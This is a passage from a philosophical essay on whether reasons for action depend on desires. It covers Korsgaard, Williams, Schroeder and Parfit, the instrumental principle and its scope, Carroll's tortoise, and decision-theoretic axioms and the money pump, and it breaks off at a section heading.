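Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, gave a more general reply to both Hume and Williams. She distinguished *content scepticism*, which is doubt about whether reason by itself gives any guidance about what to do, from *motivational scepticism*, which is doubt about whether reason can move people to act. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, takes the classic form of content scepticism to be Hume's view that desires fix people's ends and reason only identifies the means. Korsgaard argued that motivational scepticism always presupposes content scepticism.

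If reason requires people to take account of what others want, then a fully rational person, who responds to what reason requires, would be moved by other people's desires. Someone who denies that reason could have this effect must therefore deny that reason requires this. To defend that denial, they need an argument about what reason requires, not just a repeated claim that reason cannot motivate.

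Korsgaard held that reasons must be able to motivate people *in so far as they are rational*, and that rage, grief, depression, distraction or illness can get in the way. We treat failures of logic similarly. A grieving man may believe that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, but fail to conclude that the match is off. We would not infer from his failure that the conclusion does not follow. Likewise, if Owen is unmoved by his family's appeals to enlist, that does not show whether they have given him no reason to do so or he is failing to respond to one.

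Korsgaard argued that if people can be moved by pure practical reason, then this capacity is part of their motivational set. Finlay reports that Williams later said he had no basic disagreement with her about this, and that he took Kant to believe only in internal reasons. A reason that everyone could reach by deliberating properly would be internal, even if it did not depend on anyone's particular tastes or projects. Williams and Korsgaard would then disagree about whether any such reasons exist, not about whether reasons must be able to motivate.

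Smith objects that direction of fit supports motivational scepticism without relying on content scepticism, because beliefs cannot contain goals, whatever reason requires. But he adds that this argument leaves open what reason requires, since a required belief or desire could still explain what a rational person goes on to want. He therefore corrects Korsgaard's thesis but keeps her main point, that facts about motivation do not show that absolute standards are impossible.

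Smith also raises a difficulty for the assumption Korsgaard shared with Williams, that reasons must be able to motivate. She cites a passage in which Kant imagines a human being who can reason about what is true but not about what to do. Suppose such a person never comes to want the means to their ends, though they are not enraged, grieving or ill. If reason requires people to take the means to their ends, this person has a reason that nothing could get them to respond to. Smith is unsure whether to reject the example or give up the assumption.

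Korsgaard's reply removes an obstacle to absolute standards but does not supply such a standard. Someone who thinks Ronnie would be irrational to walk past the drowning stranger still has to say what requirement he would violate and why it applies to him.

### Reasons that could never motivate

The link between reasons and motivation also causes trouble for desire-based theories. Sobel, who holds such a theory, argues that it is better off without the link. He imagines a distinctive taste that people are glad to have experienced once but never want to experience again. Someone who has never tried it could have a good reason to do so. Yet considering the taste itself would not motivate anyone, because people who haven't tried it don't know what it is like and those who have don't want it again. A friend's recommendation might persuade someone to try it, but then they would be motivated by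 the recommendation rather than the taste.

Sobel calls a reason *fragile* if becoming fully informed would destroy it. Such reasons are a problem for Williams, who based a person's reasons on what they would be motivated to do after sound deliberation. Deliberating with all the facts can change what a person needs. A fully informed version of you might have a refined palate and want an expensive wine that tastes to you just like a cheap one, but that desire gives you little reason to buy it.

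Sobel's solution, following Peter Railton's work on well-being and Smith's on reasons, is to treat the informed person as an adviser. Your reasons come from what your informed self would want for you as you are now. That adviser would tell you to try the strange taste once and to save your money on the wine. The reasons still depend on your attitudes, but neither you nor your adviser needs to be able to act on them directly.

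Sobel thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to whether reasons must motivate and too little to what makes something a reason. He draws an analogy with the American custom of Groundhog Day, in which a groundhog running back into its hole supposedly predicts six more weeks of winter, though nobody thinks it causes them. Informed motivation might likewise be only a sign of what people have reason to do. A Kantian could accept that rational people are always moved by their reasons and still deny that this is what makes them reasons. Someone who thinks reasons come from desires must argue for that separately.

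### Why the dancing matters to Ronnie and not to Bradley

Schroeder offers an argument that doesn't rely on motivation. The dancing gives Ronnie a reason to go to the party, but it gives Bradley none. Something must explain the difference, and the obvious explanation is that Ronnie likes dancing and Bradley doesn't.

Schroeder then looks for an explanation of reasons in general. He thinks the best place to look is reasons that vary from person to person, because we can find out what they depend on by comparing someone who has the reason with someone who lacks it. We cannot make this comparison for reasons that seem to apply to everyone, such as the reason to save a drowning stranger. If all reasons have a common explanation, we should expect it to involve the kind of psychological state that explains Ronnie's reason.

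On Schroeder's theory, Ronnie's reason is just that there will be dancing. His desire explains why this is a reason for him, but is not part of the reason. In general, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something they want. The theory therefore avoids implying that people are implausibly self-absorbed. A woman visiting a friend in hospital can think only about him, and the facts she thinks about can be her reasons for visiting, even if they would not be reasons without her affection for him.

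The most questionable step is generalizing from Ronnie's reason to all reasons. Suppose Ronnie has promised to be home by midnight and Bradley hasn't. Their reasons differ, and the promise explains why, but we wouldn't conclude that all reasons come from promises. We would say everyone has a reason to keep their promises, but only Ronnie has made one. Similarly, perhaps everyone has a reason to do what they will enjoy, but only Ronnie will enjoy the dancing. A Humean can answer that this leaves the general reason unexplained. A believer in absolute standards may reply that explanations have to stop somewhere.

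Parfit goes further and denies that desires provide reasons at all. He argues that the facts that make something worth achieving give people a reason to want it and a reason to try to get it. Wanting it adds nothing to the reason to try, which people would have even without the desire. For example, a woman who wants to cure a disease has a reason to want the cure, and a reason to do her research, because of the suffering the cure would prevent.

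Parfit allows that some reasons depend on desires indirectly. Because Ronnie likes dancing, it may be true that he would enjoy the party, or that he would be miserable and distracted if he stayed at home. These facts would give him reasons to go, but the desire itself would not. The two explanations lead to different conclusions if Ronnie wants to dance but would get no pleasure from it, would not mind missing it, and sees nothing worthwhile in it. Schroeder's theory implies that he still has a reason to go, while Parfit's apparently implies that he has none. Many people would say that Ronnie has little reason to go in this case. Humeans can answer that such an urge hardly counts as a desire.

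The two theories also differ on what makes one reason stronger than another. On most desire-based theories, a stronger desire gives a stronger reason. For Parfit, a reason's strength depends on how much the result is worth achieving, and people often want the less worthwhile thing more. He thought the deepest disagreement was about reasons for having desires, and that desire-based theories cannot allow for such reasons.

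People mostly want things that are worth having, so the two theories usually recommend the same acts. If Parfit is right, this explains how so many philosophers could be wrong about desires. It also means that ordinary cases give little evidence for either theory. Parfit's main evidence comes from strange desires, such as those of people who don't care about their own future agony.

### Too many reasons, and too few

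Critics object that desire-based theories generate absurd reasons. Suppose you want to get enough iron in your diet. Your car contains plenty of iron, so on Schroeder's theory you seem to have a reason to eat your car. Schroeder replies that you may well have such a reason, but that it carries almost no weight. People normally mention reasons only when they are worth considering, so "There is a reason for you to eat your car" sounds false because it suggests that the reason is a good one. The claim sounds less absurd if the speaker says what the reason is and admits that it is terrible.

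That reply would not be enough for the madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and could fully satisfy that desire by pressing the button. Schroeder holds that the weight of a reason depends on how much weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, and is not proportional to the strength of the desire behind it. He explains correctness by further reasons, which people share just because they are deliberating. These too must ultimately depend on desires, or the theory would have brought in an absolute standard. So Schroeder needs to show that even the madman's desires give him reasons to place little weight on his wish for war, and it is not obvious that they do.

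The opposite objection is that desire-based theories generate too few reasons. Ronnie seems to have a reason to save the drowning stranger whether or not he cares about strangers. Schroeder answers that a reason can depend on desires without depending on any particular desire. He counts an act as promoting a desire if it makes the desire's satisfaction even slightly more likely. If saving the stranger would promote every desire a person could have, anyone who wanted anything would have a reason to do it. The reason could also be weighty, because its weight does not depend on how much the act promotes the desire.

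This ingenious answer blurs the line between relative and absolute standards, because a reason could come from a person's desires and still apply to people whatever their goals are. Finlay observes that, on his reading of Williams, Schroeder's theory counts as external even though Schroeder is a Humean.

Yet it is hard to see how saving the stranger would promote Ronnie's desire to dance, since it would probably make him late. The stranger might run a dance hall and be grateful, but Ronnie's reason to save him does not seem to depend on possibilities like that. Schroeder can reply that the reason is the stranger's danger, and that the desire only explains why this is a reason for Ronnie. But many people will think dancing does not belong even in that explanation. Schroeder has shown what form a desire-based explanation of universal reasons could take, but he would also have to show that the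 explanation is true for each such reason.

### Which arguments survive

Smith's argument supports the claim that people act only when they have a desire, as long as "desire" covers every state that involves a goal. Nagel's reply still holds, because a desire that is present when someone acts may have come from recognising a reason. Williams gives a good account of the reasons people have because of their loyalties and projects, but he does not show that there are no others. In arguing against external reasons, he assumes either that reason cannot require new motivations or that "reason" means what Finlay takes him to mean.

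The link with motivation therefore does not settle where reasons come from. Korsgaard's reply shows that the link does not rule out absolute standards, and Sobel's fragile reasons give even desire-based theorists grounds to reject it. Schroeder's argument is the best of these for the relative side, because it does not depend on that link and starts from a case that nobody disputes. Its weakness is that it moves from reasons that vary with people's tastes to reasons that do not seem to vary in that way. Parfit can explain Ronnie's reason by the enjoyment and the reason to save the stranger by the value of the stranger's life. Humeans can fairly ask why enjoyment and lives give anyone reasons, and Parfit answers that they simply do.

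## Is "take the means to your ends" a demand that no desire supplies?

Humeans ask why a stranger's life should give Ronnie a reason if he doesn't care about strangers. A defender of absolute standards can ask why Ronnie should take the means to his own ends. Nearly everyone agrees that he should. But if he should because reason demands it of everyone, whatever they want, Humeans have already accepted one absolute standard and need an argument for rejecting others.

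### What the principle forbids

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states exactly what violates the instrumental principle. A person is incoherent if, at one and the same time:

- they intend to do E,
- they believe that they will do E only if they now intend to do M, and
- they do not intend to do M.

If you intend to go to Alaska and believe that a flight would get you there, you need not intend to fly, because you could go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth need not intend the pain she knows it will cause, because the pain will come anyway. She does have to intend to use her instruments, because she won't use them otherwise. Because of the word "now", a student who intends to earn a doctorate and knows that she will have to hand in some paperwork years later need not intend to do so yet. She can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. Joseph Raz concluded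 that opportunities to violate the principle may be very rare.

The principle also concerns the means a person believes are necessary. Kant wrote of the means that actually are necessary, but Korsgaard corrected him, because it is not incoherent to fail to intend a means you have never heard of.

### The challenge to Humeans

Thomas Nagel, Jean Hampton and Korsgaard have argued that Humeans cannot explain the principle that we ought to take the means to our ends. According to *Against all reason?* (Finlay 2009), the challenge is that the principle applies to people whatever they desire, so its authority cannot depend on any particular desire. Suppose Ronnie wants to dance at a party and can get there only by bus. A Humean says he ought to catch the bus because he wants to dance. But Ronnie may have no desire to be the sort of person who takes the means to his ends, and we would not excuse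 him from the principle for lacking that desire.

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, argues that the general principle of taking the means to one's ends is not hypothetical. Her example is "If you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise". The instruction to exercise applies only to people who will to be healthy, but the whole sentence applies to every rational being with a body like ours, including those who don't care about their health. Thomas Hill disagrees. He calls an imperative hypothetical if it cannot prescribe anything specific until we know the person's ends, and the general principle meets that definition. Yet he accepts that any fully rational person would follow it, and that its rationality does not rest on any premise about what human beings happen to want.

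Hill and Korsgaard differ mostly over terminology. If the principle of taking the means to your ends is a genuine standard, it applies to people whatever their goals are, so it counts as absolute. But it is very limited, because it applies equally to Kant's physician and his poisoner and does not require Ronnie to save the drowning stranger.

This matters to Kantians because it weakens a common objection to richer standards of rationality. Many people find it mysterious that anyone could be bound by an "ought" that doesn't come from what they want, and doubt that such an "ought" fits into the natural world. Hampton replied that the "ought" in "you ought to take the means to your ends" is no easier to fit in. *Practical Nihilism* describes Korsgaard's strategy as making two claims. The first is that any argument that takes us from believing in no practical reasons to accepting instrumental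 ones can also take us on to categorical ones. The second is that a nihilist can raise any doubt about means and ends that an instrumentalist raises about morality or prudence.

A Humean could avoid this problem by agreeing with the nihilist, as Hume may have done, but then could not call the man on the windowsill irrational.

### Can the principle stand alone?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) defends the bolder claim that reason cannot require us to take the means to our ends unless it also requires us to have certain ends. If she is right, the popular view that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason is incoherent.

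Part of Korsgaard's argument builds on her objection to Hume that nobody could violate the principle if whatever people pursue counted as their end. She thinks a principle can guide people only if they could violate it, so the Humean must separate people's ends from their conduct. She sees two ways to do this. The Humean could say that people's ends are what they have reason to want, which lets reason judge ends after all. Or the Humean could say that their ends are what they "really want", even when they are about to do something else. But then people must have reason to do what they really want, and Korsgaard thinks this claim also goes beyond means and ends.

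Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates the worry about violation with a story from *The Little Prince*. A king who cannot bear disobedience orders the prince to stop yawning. When the prince says he can't help it, the king orders him to yawn, and when the prince finds he can't, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. Nobody disobeys this king, but he has no authority either. Hubin agrees that a theory of rationality would be just as empty if it defined people's preferences by their choices, as some economists have done.

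Humeans don't need that definition, though. In Hubin's example, Amelia wants above all to have a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace, hoping her mother will soften, but only standing up to her would work. The Humean can therefore advise Amelia to change what she is pursuing. If the relationship is hopeless and she keeps sacrificing everything else to it, the Humean can even advise her to try to stop wanting it. Her ends differ from both her conduct and her pursuits, so she can fail to serve them.

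This leaves what Hubin calls the *grounding problem*. He points out that Humeans hold two separate claims. One is that reasons pass from ends to means, which almost everyone accepts. The other is that reasons ultimately come from the agent's desires or values, which is not a claim about means. Korsgaard is right that the first claim alone produces no reasons, because there must be a reason for some end before any reason can pass to the means. Her argument is weaker against someone who treats the instrumental principle purely as a coherence requirement. If a poisoner intends to kill and believes that to do so he must now intend to buy arsenic, but does not intend to buy any, his attitudes conflict, whether or not we approve of his end.

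Korsgaard's own explanation of the principle begins with the claim that to will an end is to commit yourself to bringing it about, and so to prescribe to yourself both the end and the means it requires. On her view, someone who wills the end but neglects the means therefore breaks a law they have given themselves.

People often choose ends they do not endorse, which is a difficulty for Korsgaard's account. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, points to how readily many of us procrastinate. A teacher might skip her class to go to the beach without accepting that the pleasure of going is any reason to skip it. She can still be clever or inept about getting there, so the demand to take the means to her ends seems to apply even though she has not prescribed this end to herself in Korsgaard's sense.

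Korsgaard also argues that someone who always gave in to timidity or idleness would never really will anything, and so would not be an agent. But a person can neglect the means to one end and remain an agent. As Niko Kolodny and others have objected, her argument only gives people a reason not to fail constantly, which is weaker than a reason to take the means to their ends on each occasion.

### One murder, two readings

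Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he now intends to kill his rival, yet he does not intend to kill him. He is incoherent, but it matters a great deal how we describe what reason requires of him.

On the *narrow-scope* reading, if you intend E and believe that this requires intending M, reason requires you to intend M. The ruler meets both conditions, so reason requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what reason requires, he ought to intend a murder merely because he has made power his end. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, because the ruler seems to have created a justification just by adopting an end. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) asks how intending an end that one has no reason to adopt could provide a reason for the means. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (2011) grants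 that the idea has some initial appeal, since it would explain why we call people irrational when they neglect the means to their ends, but finds it deeply problematic.

On the *wide-scope* reading, reason requires the following of you: that, if you intend E and believe that this requires intending M, you intend M. The requirement covers the whole conditional. Let P stand for "the ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill", let K stand for "he intends to kill", and let R mean "reason requires that". The two readings are then:

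- Narrow scope: if P, then R(K).
- Wide scope: R(if P, then K).

If a ruler aims to keep power and believes that this takes a murder, the narrow reading implies that reason requires him to kill. The wide reading does not, because he can also satisfy it by giving up power or, if the evidence allows, by revising that belief. So the wide reading explains why he is incoherent without requiring him to kill.

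Critics reply that if the ruler ought to satisfy the wide requirement, and intending to kill would satisfy it, he may still seem to have at least some reason to intend to kill. This follows only if a reason to achieve something is also a reason to take any means that would achieve it. Broome gives a good counterexample. You may have reason to relieve your hunger, and killing yourself would relieve it, but many people would deny that you have any reason to kill yourself.

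A ruler who cannot give up either his ambition or his belief is a harder case. He can become coherent only by intending to kill. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to achieve, then he ought to intend the murder. A defender of the wide reading has to deny one of those premises. It is easier to deny that the ruler ought to be coherent on this occasion, but then the requirement loses much of its authority.

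The choice of reading also affects the challenge to Humeans. The narrow requirement binds only people who have the end in question, so it looks relative. The wide requirement, which avoids bootstrapping, looks more like an absolute norm because it binds everyone, whatever they intend, as Kant thought the moral law does.

Changing the scope of the demand does not solve the problem that the ruler poses for a desire-based theory of reasons. Such a theory can deny that his *intention* creates a reason, but if he wants power more than anything, it seems to imply that this desire gives him a reason to kill. That is a reason for a particular act, and he cannot satisfy it by becoming coherent in some other way.

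### Carroll's tortoise

A Humean might answer the challenge by saying that people have a desire to be instrumentally rational, and that the principle gets its authority from this desire. A puzzle Lewis Carroll published in 1895 suggests that this answer cannot work.

Carroll's Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. He also accepts that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he will not conclude that the sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it and still doesn't draw the conclusion. More premises of this kind will never help, because he is unwilling to infer anything from the premises he has.

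Suppose a woman intends to get fit and believes that to do so she must intend to exercise, but she neither intends to exercise nor gives up her end. At our suggestion, she adopts the further end of being instrumentally rational. But she doesn't take the means to her ends, so she doesn't take the means to this one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several conclusions that philosophers have drawn from cases like this.

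Peter Railton uses the argument against a sceptic who asks, "Why should I comply with the norms of practical rationality?" Railton thinks this sceptic wants to know whether being rational would serve their ends, and so is already committed to instrumental rationality. The sceptic cannot dismiss that commitment as another optional end, because the regress shows that it isn't an end. But the commitment might be a disposition or a capacity. Another end would not help the woman who wants to get fit, but someone with the capacity to match means to ends can still ask why they should exercise it.

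James Dreier concludes, in the Humeans' favour, that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. He argues that we give people reasons by connecting acts with things they already care about, and that nobody could give a reason to someone who refused to make such connections. He seems to confuse what people need in order to respond to reasons with what their reasons are. The Tortoise cannot be argued into believing that the sides are equal, but the evidence still gives him a reason to believe it. Likewise, Ronnie may need some grasp of means and ends before he can respond to the stranger's danger, but it does not follow that the danger is a reason only if saving the stranger serves Ronnie's ends.

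Korsgaard turned the argument against realists, who think that the instrumental principle states a fact about what people ought to do. She argued that someone could accept this fact and still ask why they ought to apply it. If the answer were a further fact about applying facts, they could ask the same question about that one. Realists can answer that anyone who accepts that they ought to do something but asks why they ought to do it *at all* has not understood the word "ought".

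So Carroll's argument does establish that the principle's influence on people cannot come from a desire to follow it. It leaves open whether that influence comes from a norm or only from how minds like ours work.

### Ways of refusing the challenge

Finlay thinks that Humeans can do without the norm. According to *Against All Reason?*, a satisfactory version must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that people can violate, and no version meets both conditions. Which condition fails might depend on what having an end means. If it means only wanting something, people can fail to take the means, but it would be unreasonable to expect everyone who would like to speak Greek to enrol in a course. If it means being wholly set on something, the expectation is reasonable, but someone who does nothing about learning Greek is perhaps not set on it, and so does not violate the norm.

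On Finlay's alternative, each desire for an end produces its own requirement to pursue the means, with no general norm behind these requirements. This is the most direct reply available to a Humean. Its main difficulty is the man on the windowsill, who seems set on living but still fails to pursue the means. If Finlay has to say that survival is not really the man's end, Finlay faces Korsgaard's complaint that this changes the example.

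Other philosophers accept the norm but treat it as part of theoretical reason, which governs belief. If intending to do something involves believing that you will do it, the ruler, who intends to stay in power, believes that he will. He also believes that he will stay in power only if he intends to kill, so logic requires him either to believe that he intends to kill or to give up one of those two beliefs. If he does neither, the fault lies in his beliefs, which even Hume allowed reason to criticise. However, people can intend things they don't expect to do. A cyclist may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doubt that she will, because she knows she tends to ride on autopilot. The instrumental principle applies to her too.

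Hubin keeps the Humean account of reasons but denies that it needs a foundation. He borrows an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A statute is legally valid if it passes the tests set by a legal system's basic rule. The basic rule is neither valid nor invalid, and people simply accept it. Hart compared asking whether it is valid to asking whether the metre bar in Paris, the standard for all measurements in metres, was itself correct. Similarly, Hubin says that an act is *rationally advisable* if it serves what the agent values for its own sake. Those values are neither advisable nor inadvisable, so they need no norm to endorse them.

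Warren Quinn had doubted that any such psychological fact could justify an act. He imagined a man with a bare disposition to turn on every radio he sees, and could not see how this gave him any reason to do so. Hubin agrees that the disposition gives him no reason, because valuing something involves more than a disposition to act. This answers the example, but Quinn could ask the same question about whatever else Hubin thinks valuing involves.

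Hubin's reply frees Humeans from the charge of incoherence, but it means that calling an act rationally advisable no longer recommends it. Hubin accepts this, and says he would urge committed Nazis to act *against* their reasons in this sense. A Kantian could accept all of this and say that the interesting question is what the Nazis have reason to do without qualification. Hubin allows people to judge acts from perspectives other than the agent's, and denies only that these are judgements of rational advisability. Much of his remaining disagreement with the Kantian is about which judgements should be called "rational".

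Both sides of the original dispute took for granted that we have reason to be coherent, and Kolodny and Raz question this. In 2005 Kolodny asked, in effect, why anyone should be rational, if being rational means being coherent. We can often say why a person should drop a particular end or take a particular means. It is much harder to find a reason to be coherent *as such*, which either change would satisfy equally well. Reasons for belief are evidence that something is true, while reasons for intention concern what is worth doing or would satisfy a desire. A reason to avoid the whole incoherent combination would have to bear on beliefs and intentions at once. A disposition to be coherent may be useful, but that doesn't give us a reason to be coherent in every case, because a useful disposition may not be worth exercising every time.

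One candidate for the missing reason, which Jonathan Way points out, is that intending an end without intending the means wastes mental effort, such as monitoring one's progress. Another comes from Michael Bratman, who argues that people have reason to govern themselves and that coherence is part of doing so. Neither is obviously strong enough to explain a strict requirement in the case of the ruler, since it would be better for him to waste his effort than to use it effectively.

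Kolodny suggests that the authority of coherence is only apparent. When we call people irrational, we point out a change that they already think they have reason to make. A difficult case for this account is a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up this intention. Instead, she forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary to kill him. She has acted against her own judgement, yet she seems to have corrected something. Raz's view handles this case better. He treats incoherence, like blurred vision, as a sign that someone's capacities are not working properly, without implying that they always have a reason to correct it. On this view, the woman's planning now works properly, but that isn't a good thing. However, the view makes it harder to explain why people who notice their own incoherence feel pressure to change something.

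If Kolodny or Raz is right, Korsgaard cannot use the instrumental principle as an example of an absolute norm that everyone ought to obey. Humeans want to say that Ronnie has a real reason to catch the bus, but the principle would not help them either, because it would give nobody any reasons.

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan wants to give up instrumental rationality while keeping other requirements of coherence. When a child builds a toy house, laying each block is part of building the house and buying the blocks is a precondition, but Sylvan counts neither as a means. Some people do treat their own acts as mere means, such as factory workers who see no value in their work and do it only for the pay. They seem alienated from what they are doing, and Sylvan doubts that reason would require such an attitude. On this view, ordinary activity is rational because people do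 things *for the sake of* what they value.

The argument depends on a narrow definition of "means". Most philosophers in this debate count parts and preconditions as means, so by their definition the child who intends to build the house but will not lay a block still violates the principle. The point about alienation is more substantial, though a worker who takes a dull job to feed her family may be both alienated and rational.

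### Is the relative view the default?

Robert Nozick wrote in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that instrumental rationality is the default theory, because everyone who discusses rationality can take it for granted, whatever else they believe. He did not think it was the whole of rationality. But calling it the default can suggest that anyone who wants to add absolute standards has to argue for them, while those who stop at means and ends have nothing to prove. *What's Special about Humeanism* observes that most opponents of Humeanism have argued as if the burden of proof were theirs.

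In *Instrumentalism about Practical Reason: Not by Default* (2016), Thomas Schmidt denies that the relative view has this advantage. Everyone accepts that something has gone wrong when people keep an end but neglect the means to it, and that reasons for an end carry over, in some form, to the means. Neither claim implies that wanting something gives a person a reason to pursue it. A desire-based theory needs that further claim, and Parfit rejects it. He would say that the ruler's ambition gives the ruler no reason to kill, so he rejects the Humean's theory rather than adding to it.

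Humeans also have to defend the claim that only desire provides reasons. In making it, they take a position on every case like the drowning stranger's, and agreement about means and ends does not support that position. Believing in fewer requirements than Kantians do does not make their view the default, because sceptics about practical reason believe in fewer still.

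## What can consistency demand of a person's preferences?

Unlike sceptics about practical reason, moderate Humeans hold that some combinations of preferences are irrational, even though no single preference is irrational on its own. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, is the most detailed account of which combinations are irrational. If it is correct, Humeans can criticize people's choices without judging their goals.

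### Expected utility

Decision theorists compare acts by their *expected utility*, the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome's utility is a number that represents where it stands in a person's preferences. Suppose an operation would cure a woman's chronic illness with probability 0.9 and kill her with probability 0.1. If a cure has utility 1 for her and death has utility 0, the expected utility of the operation is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9.

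If she refuses the operation, she will certainly live with the illness, so the expected utility of refusing is the utility of that life. If she gives that life a utility of 0.8, she should have the operation. Another patient, who gives it 0.95, should refuse. The two patients may agree about every fact, including the risk, but they should choose differently because they feel differently about living with the illness. Decision theory provides no grounds for criticising either feeling, or even for criticising terrible goals. If the madman gives nuclear war utility 1 and everything else utility 0, pressing the button has the highest expected utility.

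When the first patient gives life with the illness 0.8, she is indifferent between living with the illness and taking a gamble that would cure her with probability 0.8 and kill her with probability 0.2. The operation is a better gamble than that, so she prefers it. These numbers don't measure amounts of happiness, so 0.8 does not mean that life with the illness would be 80 per cent as pleasant as a healthy life.

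### The man who doesn't care what happens

Now suppose that every outcome has the same utility for a man, say 5. Whatever he does, the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to 1, so the expected utility of every act is 5. All his options tie for best, so the theory permits every act without recommending any. Learning more about his situation would not change this.

Someone who is indifferent between two options need not be paralysed. In a story associated with the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey stands halfway between two equally delicious bales of hay and hesitates until it dies. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, remarks that nobody has ever seen a person procrastinate like that. People who are indifferent just take one of the options. Taking it doesn't mean they prefer it, so we can't define a preference simply as what someone would choose.

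The indifferent man's preferences are consistent. If one of the outcomes is his own prolonged agony, a defender of absolute standards can say that the man is making a terrible mistake by not minding it, but the mistake isn't inconsistency. Consistency only governs how preferences fit together, so it can't give anyone a goal.

### The axioms and the theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from preferences. They considered preferences between *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The operation is a lottery in this sense. Their theorem relies on *axioms*, which are conditions on a person's preferences. In a standard modern version, there are four:

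- **Completeness:** given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C, and similarly for indifference.
- **Independence:** if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a lottery with some chance of A to the same lottery with B in A's place, and similarly for indifference.
- **Continuity:** if they prefer A to B and B to C, there is some lottery between A and C that they find exactly as good as B.

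The theorem is that people whose preferences satisfy these axioms rank all lotteries as if they were maximising expected utility. Their preferences determine the utilities, except for an arbitrary zero and unit, as with temperature scales. We could give the first patient's outcomes the values 12 for a cure, 10 for life with the illness and 2 for death. The operation would then have an expected utility of 11, so she should still have it.

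In this theorem, we derive the utilities from the preferences. If we tell the patient to have the operation because its expected utility is higher, we are telling her that this choice fits her other preferences, not giving her a further reason to want it. This is easy to miss because economists also use "utility" to mean what is good for a person. Broome's *'Utility'* (1991) argues that the ambiguity is very damaging and that the word should only mean a representation of preferences. Otherwise the theorem might seem to prove that rational people maximise their own good, when it applies equally to people who consistently prefer to ruin themselves.

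The case for maximising expected utility can therefore be no stronger than the case for the axioms. If the axioms are genuine requirements, they apply to people whatever their goals, so they are absolute in the same limited way as the instrumental principle.

Some consistency requirements are easy to doubt. A student torn between law and music may have no preference between them and yet not be indifferent, since an extra £100 a year for lawyers would not make the student prefer law. This violates completeness, but it hardly seems irrational.

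Independence is also open to question. Suppose a mother has one sweet and two children, and she doesn't mind which child gets it. Independence implies that she should also be indifferent between handing it to one of them and tossing a coin. Many mothers would prefer to toss the coin because it is fairer. One could defend the axiom by saying that "my daughter gets the sweet after a fair toss" and "my daughter gets the sweet because I picked her" are different outcomes. Defenders of transitivity draw the same kind of distinction, and Broome's argument against the moderate Humean depends on it.

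Leonard Savage, whose 1954 version of the theory also derives probabilities from preferences, said he would use his axioms mainly "to police my own decision for consistency". Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, ask whether reasoning could do this policing. Following Broome, they treat reasoning as a process in which people's existing attitudes lead them to form a new one. They prove that such reasoning can lead people to satisfy requirements of the form "if you have these attitudes, have this one too". But it cannot ensure that people satisfy requirements that forbid a combination of attitudes, or that demand one attitude or another where a person has none.

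Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. From the first two preferences she can reason her way to preferring A to C. But she still prefers C to A, so she now prefers each to the other. To become consistent she has to drop a preference, and this kind of reasoning only adds attitudes. Perhaps this account of reasoning is too narrow, since people do seem to drop preferences when they notice a conflict. Still, the axioms don't determine which preference she should drop, because they are wide-scope requirements, which she can meet by changing any of the original three.

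### The money pump

Transitivity has the most support of the axioms, and its best-known defence is the *money pump*. Suppose a woman has a ticket to the ballet. She prefers the opera to the ballet, a concert to the opera, and the ballet to the concert, and she will pay £1 to exchange any ticket for one she prefers. She gives a dealer her ballet ticket and £1 for an opera ticket, then the opera ticket and £1 for a concert ticket, and then the concert ticket and £1 for her original ballet ticket. She now has the ticket she started with and £3 less, and she will lose another £3 each time they repeat the trades.

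Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published this kind of argument in 1955. Rabinowicz (2006) points out in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* that the exploiter need not know anything the victim doesn't, so the victim's loss is not due to ignorance. Humeans find the argument attractive because the woman fails by her own standards. She would rather have the ballet ticket and £3 than the ballet ticket alone, and she could have kept both.

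However, the argument assumes that she is willing to pay something for each exchange. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, notes that this depends on a form of continuity, which someone who doubts that preferences need to form an orderly ranking may not accept. The argument also assumes that she considers each offer without looking ahead to the next. If she foresaw the whole series, she might refuse the first exchange, even though she prefers the opera. Later versions apply to people who know in advance what the dealer will offer, but they need further assumptions about how such people plan.

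The pump also depends on her always trading up. The economist Herbert Simon described people who *satisfice*, or take an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If the woman would be content with any of the tickets, she could keep the one she has, and her cyclic preferences would cost her nothing. Filipović also cites a 2016 review of over a hundred studies of inconsistent choice, which found no evidence that anyone had lost money in this way. That makes the pump look unimportant in practice, although there could still be something wrong with preferences that would let a dealer take her money.

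Avoiding the pump is no great achievement, either. The indifferent man is completely safe from it, because he would never pay to exchange anything.

Finally, the argument assumes that the woman ends up with what she had at the beginning. If having the ballet ticket after turning down the concert is a different outcome from simply having the ballet ticket, she has not returned to where she started. This difference matters in some cases, though it may seem a quibble in hers.

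### Maurice and the mountains

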